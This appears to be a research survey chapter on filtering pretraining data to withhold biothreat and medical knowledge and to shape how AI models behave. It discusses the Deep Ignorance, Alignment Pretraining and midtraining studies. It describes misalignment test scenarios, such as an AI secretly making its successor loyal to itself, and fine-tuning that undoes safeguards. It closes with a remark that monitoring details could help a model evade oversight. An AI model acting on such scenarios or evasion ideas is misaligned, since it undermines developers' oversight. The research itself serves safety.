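In these experiments, toxicity filters reduced toxic generation but made models worse at recognizing abuse and, in Li, Chen and colleagues' case, harder to correct afterwards. Developers also have reasons to remove other kinds of text. A polite technical paper about viruses can help somebody make a weapon, and a novel about a murderous computer may teach a model how people expect AI systems to behave. Filtering worked much better against technical knowledge than it had against abuse. Filtering text about AI helped a little, but adding good examples helped far more.

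### A blocklist and a second reading

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a safeguard that would still work in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer cannot put an output filter on a downloaded copy, and researchers had repeatedly undone safety training with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues thought a model would be much harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous facts.

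They experimented with what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, fairly harmless facts about viruses, genetics and laboratory methods that stand in for real weapons information.

Their filter has two stages. For the first, a language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program approved every training document that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including ordinary biology, so that it could keep a textbook chapter that mentioned pathogens. The classifier needed only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, because it read one document in 12.

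Dodge and colleagues had advised against filtering with word lists, but a list does less damage when it only selects pages for closer review. In the main experiment, though, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to miss as little as possible, so they filtered the pretraining corpus with the blocklist alone. This deleted 8.4% of its documents, about the same share that Google's word list had removed from C4. They used the full two-stage filter only on the last 50 billion tokens of one model's training data, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9%.

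### What the filtered models did not know

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. Scores on it can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave each answer on its own.

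On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by harmful material. Filtering had no apparent effect on scores for common sense, reading comprehension or a general exam with the biology subjects left out.

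The researchers deliberately kept the models weak, training them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and used the rest of their computing budget for comparisons. They warn that deleting so much text may have changed the models in ways that standard tests would miss.

### Three hundred million tokens of retraining

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens about the filtered subject, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The models learned some of it but remained well below the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with post-training safeguards.

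Another test trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This harmless training soon undid circuit breaking, as mathematics problems had undone much of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the parameters, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge to recover.

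Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of each model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run several thousand. They expect the obstacle to be a shortage of suitable text. The WMDP documents and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. But nobody knows how good the text would have to be, so this is a guess about cost, not a measured limit.

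### Answers from a page in front of the model

A model trained on filtered text can still use the missing facts when they are supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for much of its missing knowledge, although a person who can find the right page could also read it without the model's help.

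Circuit breaking did prevent models from using an abstract in this way, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences for downloadable models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this weakness.

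The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted scientist is using it.

They also tried replacing the dangerous documents with false ones, on the theory that it would be harder to teach the real facts to a misinformed model than to an ignorant one. A language model rewrote the biology documents twice, once with errors that a layperson would not notice and once with drastic changes. Adding these versions to the last stage of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that, despite the errors, the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Their results are a reason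 not to alter text to mislead a model, at least when the alterations are this unsystematic.

### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success was hard to reconcile with the toxicity studies. Studies by Li, Chen and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues had found filtered models less robust in some tests after safety training. When O'Brien's team tested Maini's models, a filtered model did not consistently withstand retraining better than an unfiltered one.

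To explain this, the researchers speculate that filtering affects knowledge and what they call propensities in different ways. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a developer can withhold it by deleting that part. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge. On this view, the argument that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it applies only to propensities.

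The idea is plausible. A model trained on a corpus without insults will still have read that pigs wallow in mud, that people are ashamed of being dirty, and that speakers address one another as "you", which is all it needs to call somebody a pig. But it can't work out the melting point of a particular alloy from general knowledge like this.

The explanation also fits the results of Welbl and colleagues. Their model was trained on the cleanest fifth of C4, yet it continued two in five toxic openings with toxic text. A toxic opening gives the model an example of what the filter removed, as the abstract did in the biology test. One abusive sentence is enough for the model to continue in the same tone, though it may need many pages of background for a technical subject.

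The boundary between the two categories is less clear than the explanation suggests. Models can sometimes infer knowledge as well, as Li, Tang and colleagues' models did when they worked out harmful answers about imaginary drugs from harmless facts. Models can also learn from traces of text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 acquired some basic French, although OpenAI trained it on English pages containing only a few scraps of the language. How well a filter works probably depends on how much of the missing material a model can infer from the remaining text. It can infer almost nothing of an arbitrary fact and nearly all of an insult, and many kinds of text fall in between.

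So far, filters have worked better on larger models, which suggests that inference isn't the main problem, since larger models are better at it. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering set the larger ones back further in medicine. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the larger models lost more. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at sizes nobody has tested, if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few documents that the filter misses.

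Part of the apparent contradiction also comes from measurement. O'Brien and colleagues mostly counted correct answers to factual questions, while Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a harmful request. A model that agrees to help and then produces nonsense counts as safe in the first kind of test and unsafe in the second. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave answers like this, and one, asked about bone cysts, replied that they "are a type of bacteria". A knowledge filter can therefore succeed without making a model less willing to help. This agrees with the distinction, but it also means that the two groups' results never directly conflicted.

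### Removing words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text one token at a time, because a short medical passage often appears in a page about something else. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. They treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them, much as in Wang and colleagues' method for toxic text. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read them.

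After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When the researchers deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly below unfiltered models on biology, with no loss in other subjects.

Removing tokens also made the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a leading method for making a trained model forget a subject, measuring how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as those treated with the forgetting method, while models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, who also deleted documents, found a more than tenfold advantage. The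 two studies used different forgetting methods, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text on a narrow subject, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance wrongly removing text against wrongly keeping it on a broad one. A document filter therefore won't necessarily give tenfold protection.

### Learning to refuse what one does not know

If filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject, the model might not recognize when to decline a question about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse ordinary health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally. They repeated the training from three random starting points and tested the models on questions not used in that training.

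The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions more often. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

The researchers attribute this to medical words being unfamiliar after token removal. Unfamiliarity is not a clue to toxic language, because abuse mostly uses common words.

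They tested the idea with linear probes. Models trained on filtered text were almost as good as the unfiltered model at telling medical tokens from others, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But they struggled to distinguish subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease.

How fine a distinction the model must draw seems to explain the toxicity results better than the difference between knowledge and disposition alone. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models lost the most performance on hateful statements written to fool a detector, where the distinctions are fine, and little on cruder remarks. A medical filter caused the same kind of loss when the researchers asked for finer distinctions. Refusing all medical questions is simple, but a public health department might want a model that answers questions about vaccination and refuses a few dangerous ones about the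 same virus. A model that had never read about viruses would probably struggle to learn the difference.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus with medical text removed, and also regularly adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting such text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match the unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. *IF-GUIDE*'s penalty on toxic tokens had likewise reduced abuse more than replacing the toxic documents. Both methods worked better than withholding the text, but the models had to process some of it during training.

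### The blocklist for robots

Text about AI more directly raises the question of how a model is disposed to behave. When a developer tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, and much of the text about AI in its training data is science fiction or warnings from safety researchers. Some researchers therefore worry that stories about hostile AI make models behave like the machines in the stories.

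*Alignment Pretraining* tests this idea, again with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on about 550 billion tokens. It shares a researcher with *Deep Ignorance* and uses that paper's unfiltered pretrained model as the starting point for the comparison. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

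The filter deleted any document that contained certain terms, including the names of AI companies and of fictional computers such as HAL 9000. Other terms, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter deleted 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including a news report on a public meeting about military ethics that mentioned a mine-clearing robot, and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. Technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered the filter most often. The researchers wanted to catch everything, and they say the list would be too crude for a commercial model.

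To test the models, they had Anthropic's Claude write 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the action its developers would not want. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks, so the textbook scenarios test whether the documents' effect carried over to new cases.

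| Training data | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

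The two right-hand columns come from tests in which the researchers also instructed the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate on the article scenarios by about 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by about 36. When the good examples were already included, filtering lowered the rate by only five more points, and by only two after post-training. The researchers conclude that this gain does not justify the effort of filtering and the loss of useful text.

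A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 44.7% looks more like indecision than hostility. The filtered model may also have had few ideas about AI systems. On a personality test given to the models as AI assistants, its answers were closer to chance than the other models' answers. The researchers took this as a sign that it had little idea of how an AI assistant should behave, and good examples supplied that idea.

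Many of these documents described an AI system that considers a harmful action and its attractions, then decides against it and explains why. The researchers connect this to the toxicity studies because they think the filtered model had learned little about the considerations that arise in high-stakes decisions. The documents resemble Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages more than Li, Chen and colleagues' raw 4chan posts, because they include a judgement of the bad option.

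The model with bad examples is the closer parallel to the 4chan experiment. It was the worst of the base models on the article scenarios, but after post-training it was the best of the three, scoring 20.9% compared with 27.7% for the filtered model and 33.5% for the unfiltered one (lower is better). The researchers say this may be the effect Li, Chen and colleagues described.

But the benefit depended on when the bad examples came. When the researchers added them only in the last tenth of base model training, or only at the very end, misalignment after post-training was about 42%, well above the unfiltered model's rate. The model trained with bad examples throughout had begun to improve before post-training, while it was still being trained on more of them, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They had the resources for only one training run per condition. The results tentatively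 support the 4chan finding in a model several times larger, but they are a poor reason to train a model on stories about hostile AI.

The scenarios and the artificial documents also had much in common because both were based on the same articles. The good behaviour did carry over to the unfamiliar questions in the textbook scenarios, though these were still short dilemmas with two answers. Less direct material worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers tried out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include friendly AI characters, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and a second set of stories about a virtuous character. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and the researchers think their small models may not have been able to apply a character's good conduct to a question such as how to design a successor.

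General ability fell slightly. Average scores on seven tests were 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one, and 45% to 47% for the models with good examples.

### How long a good disposition lasts

The good-example model's rate on article scenarios was almost unchanged after post-training, at 9.3%. Further training on about 728 million tokens of harmless data (Python code and multiple-choice questions) also changed the models' rates little.

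The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on small sets of subtly harmful answers about medicine, money or extreme sports. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and no pretraining mixture gave consistent protection against it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar weakness in models with up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on documents chosen by the developer. The researchers invented a shipping business in which a dispatcher chooses a crew, either by following a charter of seven rules or by taking the cheapest offer. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both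 motives led to the same crew. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) to favour profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

In conversation, that model could still describe the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. The few contrary examples had changed its behaviour without removing its knowledge, which is good evidence that one can change without the other. Behaviour was also easier to change. It took only 164 examples to reverse a preference, whereas filtered models remained largely ignorant of biology after 305 million tokens of determined retraining. A model that already understands two behaviours can switch between them with little training, but it has to learn missing facts from scratch.

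Baines and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning covered only five of the seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules but never showed anyone obeying them.

*Alignment Pretraining* suggests treating knowledge and conduct differently when filtering text about AI. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model evade that monitoring, and filtering out the account might keep the model from learning how it works. Stories and arguments about AI misbehaviour could stay in the corpus, accompanied by explanations and many examples of good behaviour. Nobody has yet trained a model on such a mixture.
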